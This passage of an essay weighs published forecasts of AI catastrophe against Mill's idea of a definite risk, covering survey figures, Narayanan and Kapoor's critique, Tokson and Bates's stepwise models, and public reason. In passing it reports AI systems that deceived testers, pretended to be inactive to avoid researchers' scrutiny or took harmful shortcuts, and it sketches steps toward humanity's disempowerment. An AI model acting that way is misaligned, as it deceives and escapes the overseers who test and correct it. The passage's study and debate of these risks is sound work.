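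If ten people give estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, almost exactly what AI Impacts found. The two highest estimates account for most of the mean. Someone reporting a survey like this could therefore accurately say that researchers put the risk at either 5% or 16%.

The format in which people answer can also affect their estimates. In 2023 the Institute published an experiment that asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. Since the format alone produced a 750,000-fold difference, most of the public cannot have had a settled figure in mind. Experts may be less easily swayed by the format.

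The table below sets published estimates beside those of one invented forecaster.

| Outcome | By | Condition | Published estimate | Invented forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | 62% (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 60% |
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | No new safety measures | 21.5% (mean, Saeri and colleagues) | 20% |
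| An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 10% |
| An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | 2% (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 2% |
| An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | 0.08% (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.1% |
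| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022 tournament) | 0.4% |

Her estimates are consistent with one another. If she considers rapid and slow progress equally likely and ignores anything in between, her overall estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 6%. Her 0.4% for extinction then follows if she thinks about one such catastrophe in fifteen would leave no survivors. Quoting her as saying either 20% or 0.4% would be accurate, although the first figure is 50 times the second.

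Combining conditional figures in this way is hard in practice because it requires a probability for each scenario. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an early report on its panel after critics objected. The panellists had predicted how the panel would later classify the pace of progress, but the Institute had presented their answers as the probability of each scenario.

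The table shows only that one person could hold all six views. The tournament and the Delphi study questioned different people, so the table cannot show that any participant in either does.

### The disagreement that remains

In some of the studies, people disagreed even when they answered the same question about the same period. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups' estimates were still about 170 times apart after they had worked together on their differences. Averages cannot explain the spread within the Delphi panel either, because it is among individual answers.

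Superforecasters on the 2026 panel were slightly more inclined than experts to expect an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths, although superforecasters in 2022 had thought extinction much less likely than AI experts did. The comparison is loose because the two exercises involved different people, four years apart. It suggests that many superforecasters expect AI to cause serious accidents but doubt the steps that lead from there to human extinction.

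Some of their arguments from 2022 concern those steps. They said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. This is a good argument against extinction, but it hardly applies to permanent disempowerment, which those people may well survive. An expert who includes disempowerment, as the AI Impacts question does, can accept the argument and still give a high figure.

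The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would first frighten governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Part of the disagreement is therefore about politics, which technical knowledge of AI does not settle.

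To find out why experts disagree, Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements but did not ask for probabilities. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Field concludes that some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is.

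Field also suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. He asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying in existence, whatever their final aims are. Only 21% knew this concept well or fairly well, and those who knew it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, and the survey results fit either explanation. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about some standard machine learning concepts.

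Field's two camps also overlap. In his survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these shares total 120%, at least 20% of respondents agreed with both. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and hears others say 50% could reasonably hold both views.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the premises in arguments about existential risk from AI into five kinds. Causal claims made up 29% of all premises but 40% of those at the root of a disagreement. Forecasts made up 11% of all premises and 26% of those at the root, while factual claims made up 39% and 19%. Definitions accounted for about 3% of the premises at the root, and value judgements were about as common there as among premises overall.

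Uncertainty about what "doom" means makes published percentages hard to compare, but people who are actually arguing seem to differ mostly over how AI systems would behave and what would follow. They often agree on what has already happened, so more facts of that kind would probably do little to bring them together unless the facts tested one side's account of causes. Saeri and colleagues reach a similar view from their own panel. They report more disagreement about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record to anchor an estimate, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

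Persuasion has had little effect so far. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about powerful technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for him to be confident that the reading was the cause. Months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament also failed to bring the experts and superforecasters into agreement.

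The tournament's forecasts also contain evidence that some of the disagreement has nothing to do with AI. People who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for others. Some forecasters may be more pessimistic in general, or more willing to give a large number when no record exists to check it against. If so, part of the gap between two people's estimates of extinction risk from AI would remain even if they agreed about everything AI systems can do.

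## Whether the estimates count as knowledge of a risk

On the evidence reading, a risk is definite only if somebody has established it on grounds that others can inspect. A published figure of 5% or 20% cannot do this alone, since it may summarise a great deal of evidence or none. Mill considered what entitles anybody to state the probability of an event in a chapter of *A System of Logic*, his treatise on how evidence supports conclusions, published in 1843, sixteen years before *On Liberty*. He later changed his answer, so it matters which edition a quotation comes from.

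### Mill's attack on Laplace

Mill was attacking Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who had given the theory of probability its standard form. Laplace thought a person could calculate chances if he knew that exactly one of several events would happen and had no reason to expect any of them more than the others. A die must land on one of six faces, and nobody has a reason to expect one face more than another, so the probability of an ace is one-sixth.

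Mill reached the same figure differently in the 1843 version of his chapter, which *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume VIII* reprints in an appendix because he rewrote so much of it for the second edition in 1846. He says that an ace has a probability of one-sixth because experience shows that aces make up about a sixth of any large number of throws. He thinks this frequency is all we need to know. If a north wind blows on one day in ten, the chance of a north wind on any given day is one-tenth, however often the other winds blow.

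Mill thought that without such a record there was nothing to calculate. He mocked the idea that someone could find the probability that the inhabitants of Saturn have red hair by counting the possible colours. Where we have no evidence, he wrote, the only rational course is "entire suspension of judgment". He wrote that people who calculate chances from too few instances "convert mere ignorance into dangerous error by clothing it in the garb of knowledge". That last remark would suit critics of AI forecasts very well, but neither remark appears in the revised chapter.

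### What Mill withdrew and what he kept

Skyrms (2018), in *Mill's Conversion*, credits the revision to Mill's correspondence with the astronomer Sir John Herschel. In the revised chapter, *Of The Calculation Of Chances*, Mill says he no longer believes Laplace's theory contains the basic fallacy he had found in it. He now calls probability "a mere name for the degree of ground" that somebody has for expecting an event. If I know only a man's name and then learn that he is in the last stage of consumption, the probability that he will die this year changes completely for me, although nothing has changed for him.

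Mill illustrates the new view with a box of black and white balls. Someone who doesn't know which colour is more common should treat the colour of the next ball as an even bet, even if he knows that there are 99 balls of one colour and one of the other. If the box holds white, black and red balls in unknown proportions, he should want odds of two to one before betting on white.

Skyrms describes this as a move to a thoroughly Bayesian position, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Mill's definition is stricter than that label may suggest, because it concerns the expectation "we are warranted in entertaining by our present evidence". A gambler who feels certain that his horse will win has a very high subjective probability, perhaps without any evidence for it. Published estimates of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities, and they are also probabilities in Mill's sense only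 if our present evidence warrants them.

Mill could also think of no case outside games of chance in which we ought to be satisfied with an estimate based, like Laplace's, on equal ignorance. The slightest reason to suspect that the box contained more white balls would upset the calculation. The method also needs an agreed list of possibilities, which we have for a box of coloured balls but not for the future of AI. Someone who lists only "extinction" and "no extinction" gets a 50% chance of extinction. Adding "permanent disempowerment" lowers it to a third, and adding more possibilities would lower it as far as he liked.

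In the revised chapter, Mill says that a small improvement in the data is more useful than the most elaborate calculation. He complains that mathematicians ignored this when they calculated how far to trust witnesses and juries, and he calls such misuse "the real opprobrium of mathematics".

Mill objects to the proposal to judge a witness by the proportion of true statements that people make in general, because we can learn very little from an average about one person on one occasion. A sensible judge looks instead at whether the witness's story is consistent, how he holds up under cross-examination, and what he stands to gain.

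Mathematicians who applied probability to juries assumed that each juror is at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and concluded that a large enough jury would almost never make a mistake. If 101 jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But Mill points out that a difficult case or a common prejudice can mislead all the jurors in the same way. If this cuts each juror's chance of being right to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding jurors will make a wrong verdict even more likely.

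Mill thought we can sometimes act without a numerical estimate. Suppose a gambler keeps throwing aces. Mill says nobody can estimate precisely the probability that the man has loaded his die, but the chance of an honest run shrinks so fast that the imprecision soon doesn't matter. With a fair die, the probability of four aces in a row is 1 in 1,296. Even someone who began by thinking that only one gambler in a hundred cheats should now strongly suspect this one. Mill adds that we must be able to repeat the experiment.

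### The case that the AI figures have no basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could justify her estimate to a sceptic by citing past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or pointing to her own record, but that none of these is possible for extinction from AI. They object to these particular estimates because they vary enormously and have no such support, but they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

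Forecasts from past cases depend on a reference class, the set of earlier events that the forecaster treats as similar. An insurer has to choose one too, but the choice might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent twenty years studying forecasters, defends looking for reference classes even for unusual political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had left before, but a forecaster could still compare the situation with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements.

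Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. They say none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid strike. Nobody has observed an impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture around the world. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The best-known attempts to make similar estimates for AI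 assume that a machine would need roughly as much computation as a human brain to match one. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than the asteroid modelling, and it does not bear on loss of control.

The remaining basis for the estimates is the forecaster's judgement. The participants in the 2022 tournament explained their reasons at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation that anyone might offer. One example was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Another was that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

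Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that self-selection, among forecasters as well as AI researchers, makes the estimates too high. Averaging many answers would not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share, a point Mill made about juries. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might instead guess too low, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

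### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that we should trust a forecaster who offers no argument just because she has usually been right. They use a thought experiment to argue that we can learn almost nothing from her score on ordinary questions about how she handles very unlikely events.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are two common rules for scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

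Suppose forecasters F and G predict different sets of events, and the true probabilities of those events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does the same, except that he never reports a probability below ε = 0.01.

F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. F's expected advantage on these events is tiny. With the Brier score, it equals the square of the gap between G's forecast and the true probability, which averages ε²/3. With the logarithmic score, it averages about ε/4. Averaged over all the forecasts, the advantage is ε³/3 with the Brier score and about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score.

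Luck can easily hide a difference this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of both kinds of score at roughly 0.1, so after N forecasts an average score will typically be off by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage stands out only when it is larger than this, so N must be larger than 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage. That means more than 0.1/ε⁴ forecasts for an advantage of ε², and more than 0.1/ε⁶ for an advantage of ε³.

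| Scoring rule | F's average advantage on the rare events | F's average advantage over all events | Forecasts needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ε/4 | ε²/4, or 0.000025 | 1/ε⁴, or 100 million |
| Brier | ε²/3 | ε³/3, or 0.00000033 | 1/ε⁶, or one trillion |

These totals are so large partly because F and G predict different events, so chance affects their results separately. If both answered the same questions, the effects of chance would cancel out except on the rare events, and a similar calculation shows that about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule.

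A more direct test would set aside the overall scores and count how many events happened when G said 1%. Over 2,000 such forecasts, about 10 of the events would have happened, rather than the 20 or so expected if G were calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling a habit of overestimating tiny risks "simply empirically undetectable".

But the 2,000 rare events would have to be informative about AI. A forecaster who is well calibrated on unlikely earthquakes and election upsets has not shown that she can forecast the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet. So the main obstacle is again the lack of a reference class. Another is the long wait for results, which researchers have tried to avoid by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This gave good results on questions about Covid-19 policies, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to work badly for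 extinction, since forecasters who have no new evidence will probably just start from the medians of the last tournament.

### Estimating the risk in steps

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that extinction from AI lacks precedent only when treated as a single event. He divides it into three parts: researchers develop AI more capable than humans, they fail to align it with human goals, and a species displaced by a more capable one dies out. Each part has precedents, and he would estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results.

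He supports the first claim with chess, Go and standardised tests, in which AI already beats people. He supports the second with two examples: a system that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted the data because that was quickest, and another that pretended to be inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. He adds that companies and employees often fail to serve the people they work for. He supports the third by pointing out that other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the Earth.

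These examples are much better evidence for some parts than for others. A system that deletes the data it should be sorting shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not how often a far more capable system would behave that way, or whether its developers would notice in time. To use invented figures, someone who puts the three parts at 80%, 30% and 20% gets 4.8%, while someone who puts them at 40%, 10% and 2% gets 0.08%, sixty times less. Tokson's precedents are compatible with both estimates. He concedes that none of them is the same as an AI extinction scenario, but says this is true of the precedents for any novel event.

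*A System of Logic* offers some support for Tokson's method. In the revised chapter, Mill says that we can estimate an event's probability more reliably from its causes than by merely counting past events. He thinks that one occurrence gives us reason to expect another only because it proves that "a cause adequate to produce it" exists or may exist. By that test, the data-sorting system is evidence that something in AI training can cause unwanted behaviour, but not evidence of a cause adequate to kill everybody. Mill adds that in practice nearly all useful numbers come from counting events such as deaths and shipwrecks, because we can seldom observe the causes well enough.

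In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, Bates tried to take the uncertainty about each step into account. He used a model that Joseph Carlsmith had published in 2021, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step given the previous ones. Their average answers were:

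| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There will be strong incentives to build artificial general intelligence | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody will deliberately give the systems a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| Some systems will get the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The damage will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
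| This will amount to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

(Bates included the third step to separate AI that is out of control from AI that people misuse.) Multiplied together, these averages give 18.7%.

Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. He summarised all the results by their geometric mean, an average found by multiplying numbers together and taking a root, and got 1.6%.

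The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a final step at 100% does not change that. Bates concludes that the mean is misleading and that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

The 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe, however, as Mill's box illustrates. Either 99% of the balls are white or 1% are, and we don't know which. The ordinary mean of these figures is 50%, the even chance that Mill says we should act on. Their geometric mean is about 10%, but by the same reasoning the chance of drawing a black ball would also be about 10%, and the two chances must add up to 100%. If Bates's 5,000 results are equally plausible descriptions of our world, the chance of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, which is still close to 18.7%.

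Bates's model can still help identify what is worth finding out. He finds that answers to the fifth step, on whether the damage would grow until humanity lost power, separate safe worlds from dangerous ones especially well. He also says that his survey had design faults and that his results depend on the structure of the model. He doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible, and says he would think very hard about donating bone marrow to a stranger if it carried a 1.6% chance of killing him.

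The randomness in his simulation comes entirely from differences of opinion among the 42 people. The simulation doesn't measure how an AI system behaves. Mill complained about people who would rather calculate the probabilities for someone "half informed about a case" than look for better information.

### Forecasts that have come due

Defenders of forecasting say that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts in vaguer words. "Unlikely" can mean 30% to one reader and 1% to another. Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have a rough figure in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that an optimist's figure would be something like 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably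 increase the risk of extinction, and there is no record that could establish that either.

Defenders can also cite successes with unusual events. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It reached 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. The case shows that forecasters can do well on an event with no close precedent when evidence is coming in and the answer is weeks away, but forecasts of extinction by 2100 have neither advantage.

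Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can usefully predict AI milestones such as benchmark results, but they warn that a milestone may mean less than its name suggests. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure, but only because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

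Some forecasts of AI milestones can now be checked, and most of the errors were underestimates of progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

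Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve did not necessarily underestimate its danger. But the superforecasters thought extinction much more likely if human-level AI arrived by 2070, so if they expected human-level AI too late, their overall estimate of extinction risk was too low by their own reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if we trust either group, we should trust superforecasters over AI experts, but the experts did better on the mathematics Olympiad question.

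### What Mill's own standard would accept

In 1843, Mill would have agreed almost completely with Narayanan and Kapoor. There is no frequency for extinction from AI, so he would have told us to suspend judgement. By the time he wrote *On Liberty*, he had given up that position and would have let a forecaster state a probability without a record, as long as her evidence warranted it. He would probably have questioned her closely about that evidence and taken little interest in her average score.

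Very few of the published figures would meet this standard. The reasons forecasters gave in the tournament may justify some worry about extinction, but they don't support 3% over 0.3% or 10%. Mill would give no weight to the figures' precision, or to agreement among many people if they had all relied on the same speculation.

But it does not follow that he would treat the risk as zero. If probability is the degree of ground for expecting an event, someone who says one in a million needs grounds just as much as someone who says 10%. Poor evidence is no reason to prefer the smaller number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer with their own example of a forecaster who predicts, without any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We rightly ignore him, and a society that gave every imaginable disaster a serious probability would have no time for anything but guarding against them. This is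 a good reason to ask for some positive evidence before taking a danger seriously. There is no such evidence that aliens will land, but some AI systems have at least behaved in ways their developers didn't intend.

These cases are more like the gambler's aces than the inhabitants of Saturn. Researchers can test AI systems repeatedly, and each time one deceives its testers or finds a harmful shortcut, they have more reason to think that the cause lies in how developers train these systems. They don't need an exact probability to conclude this. They cannot repeatedly test the later steps towards extinction, and the evidence for those steps consists of arguments and analogies. So on the evidence reading, the tendency of AI systems to misbehave can count as known, while the claim that it could end in extinction is still a conjecture, though there are some reasons for it.

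## Whether disagreement among experts makes a risk indefinite

The later steps from misbehaving AI systems to extinction are still conjecture, and well-informed people judge that conjecture very differently. Someone who opposes restrictions on AI might therefore leave the evidence aside and appeal to the disagreement itself. In Mill's terms, the argument would run like this:

1. Society has jurisdiction over a person's conduct only if the conduct causes definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to others.
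2. A risk is definite only if competent judges broadly agree about it.
3. Competent judges do not broadly agree about the risk of an AI catastrophe.
4. So society has no jurisdiction over frontier developers on account of that risk.

Jurisdiction is only the right to consider interfering, so the conclusion is a strong one. Where society lacks jurisdiction, Mill says "there is no room" even to ask whether interference would promote the general welfare.

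The conclusion follows from the three claims above it. The claim about jurisdiction goes slightly further than the clause, because Mill says there that a definite risk is enough to take a case out of the province of liberty, not that one is necessary. But in the next sentence he tells society to put up with merely contingent injuries, so the claim is a fair reading of him. The claim that judges disagree is also fair, at least about extinction. The argument therefore depends on whether people must agree about a risk before it can be definite.

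Mill never says that disagreement among experts makes a risk indefinite, and no reading of "definite" implies it. On the specificity reading, two engineers can disagree about whether a dam will hold and still agree about which village it would flood. On the likelihood reading, the risk is definite if the dam is likely enough to fail, whether or not the engineers agree. The evidence reading comes closest to implying it, because people who inspect the same good evidence often agree. For someone who can't judge the evidence, agreement among those who can may be the best available sign that it is good. But experts can agree on the basis of poor evidence, like Mill's jurors who share a prejudice, and can disagree even when the evidence is good.

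The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, a case where the evidence was good. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months earlier he had warned his managers that the seals might fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, but they overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The shuttle launched and all seven crew members died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, while its management said it was aiming for 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost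 two shuttles.

A risk can be definite without agreement about it. Otherwise, the danger to the Challenger crew would have been indefinite until the rocket exploded, because the people who wanted to launch did not accept the engineers' reasons. But the case doesn't show that the people who now warn of extinction from AI are right. Boisjoly and his colleagues were warning about a part they knew in detail, and Price concedes that the link between the experts and the danger is much less direct for AI.

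### Agreeing about a threshold but not about a number

Suppose two constables disagree about how often a man hits somebody when he is drunk. One says every second evening and the other says every fifth. The magistrate does not have to decide who is right, because both figures are far higher than any town would tolerate.

Estimates of AI risk can work in the same way. Suppose a legislature treats a danger of human extinction as definite if it has at least a 0.1% chance of happening by 2100. (Real legislatures and courts have drawn their lines differently.) If three experts put the chance at 0.01%, 1% and 20%, the last two agree that the risk is definite by this standard, although one estimate is twenty times the other.

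The real forecasts partly fit this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor report the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Among AI experts, the top quarter gave 12% or more and the bottom quarter gave 0.25% or less. The first figure is 48 times the second, but both are above the line of 1 in 1,000, so at least three-quarters of the AI experts put the risk above it. The median superforecaster, at 0.38%, did too. The bottom quarter of superforecasters gave figures that are hard to tell from zero on the published graph, and most of them were probably below the line.

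If the legislature had set the threshold at 1 in 100, the AI experts would have been divided, and about three-quarters of the superforecasters would have put the risk at or below it. How much the experts disagree therefore depends on the threshold the legislature chooses.

This still leaves the expert who said 0.01%. An obvious way to deal with him is to combine all three estimates and compare the result with the line. Their arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 7.0%. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the three multiplied together, is 0.58%. Both are above 0.1%, so here the choice of method happens not to matter. If the line were at 1 in 100, it would decide the question. Adding one more expert can also change the result:

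| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0.58% |
| The same, plus one in a million | 5.3% | 0.07% |
| The same, plus zero | 5.3% | 0% |

With the geometric mean, one estimate of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other estimates are. High estimates pull up the arithmetic mean, so a panel of 200 still reaches the 0.1% line if one person says 20% and the other 199 say zero. Pooling can't settle the dispute, because someone has to choose the method and the panel first, and each choice favours one side.

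If a government considered all the experts equally likely to be right, it should use the arithmetic mean of their estimates, for the same reason that Mill would treat the colour of an unknown ball as an even bet. But the experts also disagree about which of them is likely to be right. The government could give more weight to the sceptic, but it would have to be very sure of him to keep the total below the line, because even a 1 in 200 chance that the 20% figure was right would contribute 0.1%, which is enough to reach it.

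Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that the chance of a mistake often dominates the assessment of unlikely disasters. They reply that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so any allowance for error is another guess. This is true, but the same objection applies equally to a government that feels 99.5% sure that the worried expert is mistaken.

Wherever the legislature sets its probability threshold for a definite risk, some reasonable person's estimate may fall below it. About one in twenty of the tournament's nonzero forecasts were around one in a million or lower. The legislature could lower the threshold until no estimate fell below it, but it would then have to treat countless trivial dangers as definite. Keeping the threshold and requiring every reasonable expert's estimate to be above it would let the least worried expert decide for everyone.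 If nineteen toxicologists think a factory's waste is poisoning a river and one sincerely thinks it is harmless, the town surely has the right to consider stopping the factory.

Mill does not require competent judges to be unanimous. In his later book *Utilitarianism*, he lets the majority decide when people who know two pleasures disagree about which is better. The argument from disagreement requires only "broad" agreement, so it could allow for the lone toxicologist, but its defenders have to say how broad the agreement must be, and about which threshold. If the threshold were 1 in 1,000, the AI experts in the tournament might well agree broadly enough.

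### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor make a political version of the argument that does not depend on the word "definite". They hold that a state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast depends on the forecaster to explain it, and explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and some people bear far more of the cost than others. Even if a forecast of 10% were correct, a government would be wrong to act on it if it could not explain the number to the people affected.

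The principle belongs to the public reason tradition, whose best-known defender is the American philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that the tradition starts from the view that some disagreement comes from prejudice or self-interest, but some arises from the normal working of human reason under fairly good conditions. If so, a government owes its citizens reasons they could accept, even when it is right.

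Liberal theorists have had trouble deciding what this means for science. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* cites Rawls as allowing appeals to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* objects that Rawls never says when science is non-controversial. If doubt among ordinary citizens is enough to make a conclusion controversial, even very well supported science may be unusable. *Should Liberal Communities Respect Bad Believers* (2024) describes this problem in the case of climate change, where some people who aren't plainly irrational doubt the central findings.

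*Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* proposes that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if there is a consensus on it among scientific experts in the relevant well-functioning institutions. This is very close to saying that a risk is definite only if competent judges agree about it. The rule would let a government base climate policy on the science even if some citizens are sceptical, but it would stop a government from relying on the claim that AI has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction.

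However, the same rule would stop the government from relying on the claim that the chance is lower than that, since experts do not agree about that either. Experts do accept that they disagree, so a government could say, without contradicting any of them, that many qualified people consider the danger serious and that nobody has shown they are wrong. It would still have to persuade people that this is enough to justify a restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody has shown that aliens will not land either.

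Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, suggests a less demanding test, which rules out only claims that reject established scientific facts. He contrasts young-Earth creationists, who deny the basics of evolutionary biology, with the biologists Gould and Wilson, who accept evolution even though their theories may be minority views. By this test, the expert who puts the risk at 0.01% and the one who puts it at 20% both offer a reason a government may consider. The test doesn't determine which of them the government should believe. It is rather like jurisdiction in Mill, which opens a question to discussion without answering it.

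Tokson objects more bluntly that the principle, if taken seriously, would invalidate a large part of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Taken literally, it surely would, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many speed limits, building codes and taxes. Tokson adds that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks, although he admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

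He weakens his case by claiming that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the share who did so was barely over half at most, and well under half with one wording of the question.

A defender could try to save the principle by limiting it to "fundamental political questions", as Rawls limits public reason in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. That would exclude speed limits and most building codes. But rules about testing a commercial product before its release are ordinary regulation too, so the narrower principle would probably not protect AI companies from them. It might still protect people who want to publish a model openly, if publishing a model is a form of expression.

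Narayanan and Kapoor also narrow the principle by saying that justifying a forecast to every reasonable person matters less for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. This is sensible, but it makes the principle a matter of degree. If the agreement a policy needs depends on what is at stake, a policy that might prevent a much greater disaster may also need less, and they can't dismiss that possibility by citing disagreement.

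### Mill on acting when others disagree

Mill discusses acting on disputed opinions in the second chapter of *On Liberty*, but he gives some of the memorable lines to an opponent. The opponent, who wants to suppress doctrines that he considers harmful, concedes that we are never absolutely certain but says we have "assurance sufficient for the purposes of human life". He points out that governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. An advocate of AI regulation who quotes these lines as Mill's is mistaking an argument for censorship for Mill's own view.

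Mill accepts that we have to act on opinions that may be wrong. But he sees a great difference between presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, and presuming it true to stop people from refuting it. He says that only the freedom to contradict an opinion "justifies us in assuming its truth for purposes of action". So he can't think that we must always wait for people to stop contradicting an opinion before we act on it, and he wants dissenters to go on arguing while we act.

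This is strong evidence against the argument from disagreement, but it does not settle which opinion a government should act on. Nobody has refuted the 0.01% estimate or the 20% estimate, and they can't both be right. Mill says we should trust the judgement of someone who has sought out and answered objections, and that such a person may rank his own judgement above that of a multitude who have not. But the forecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months hearing each other's objections and still disagreed.

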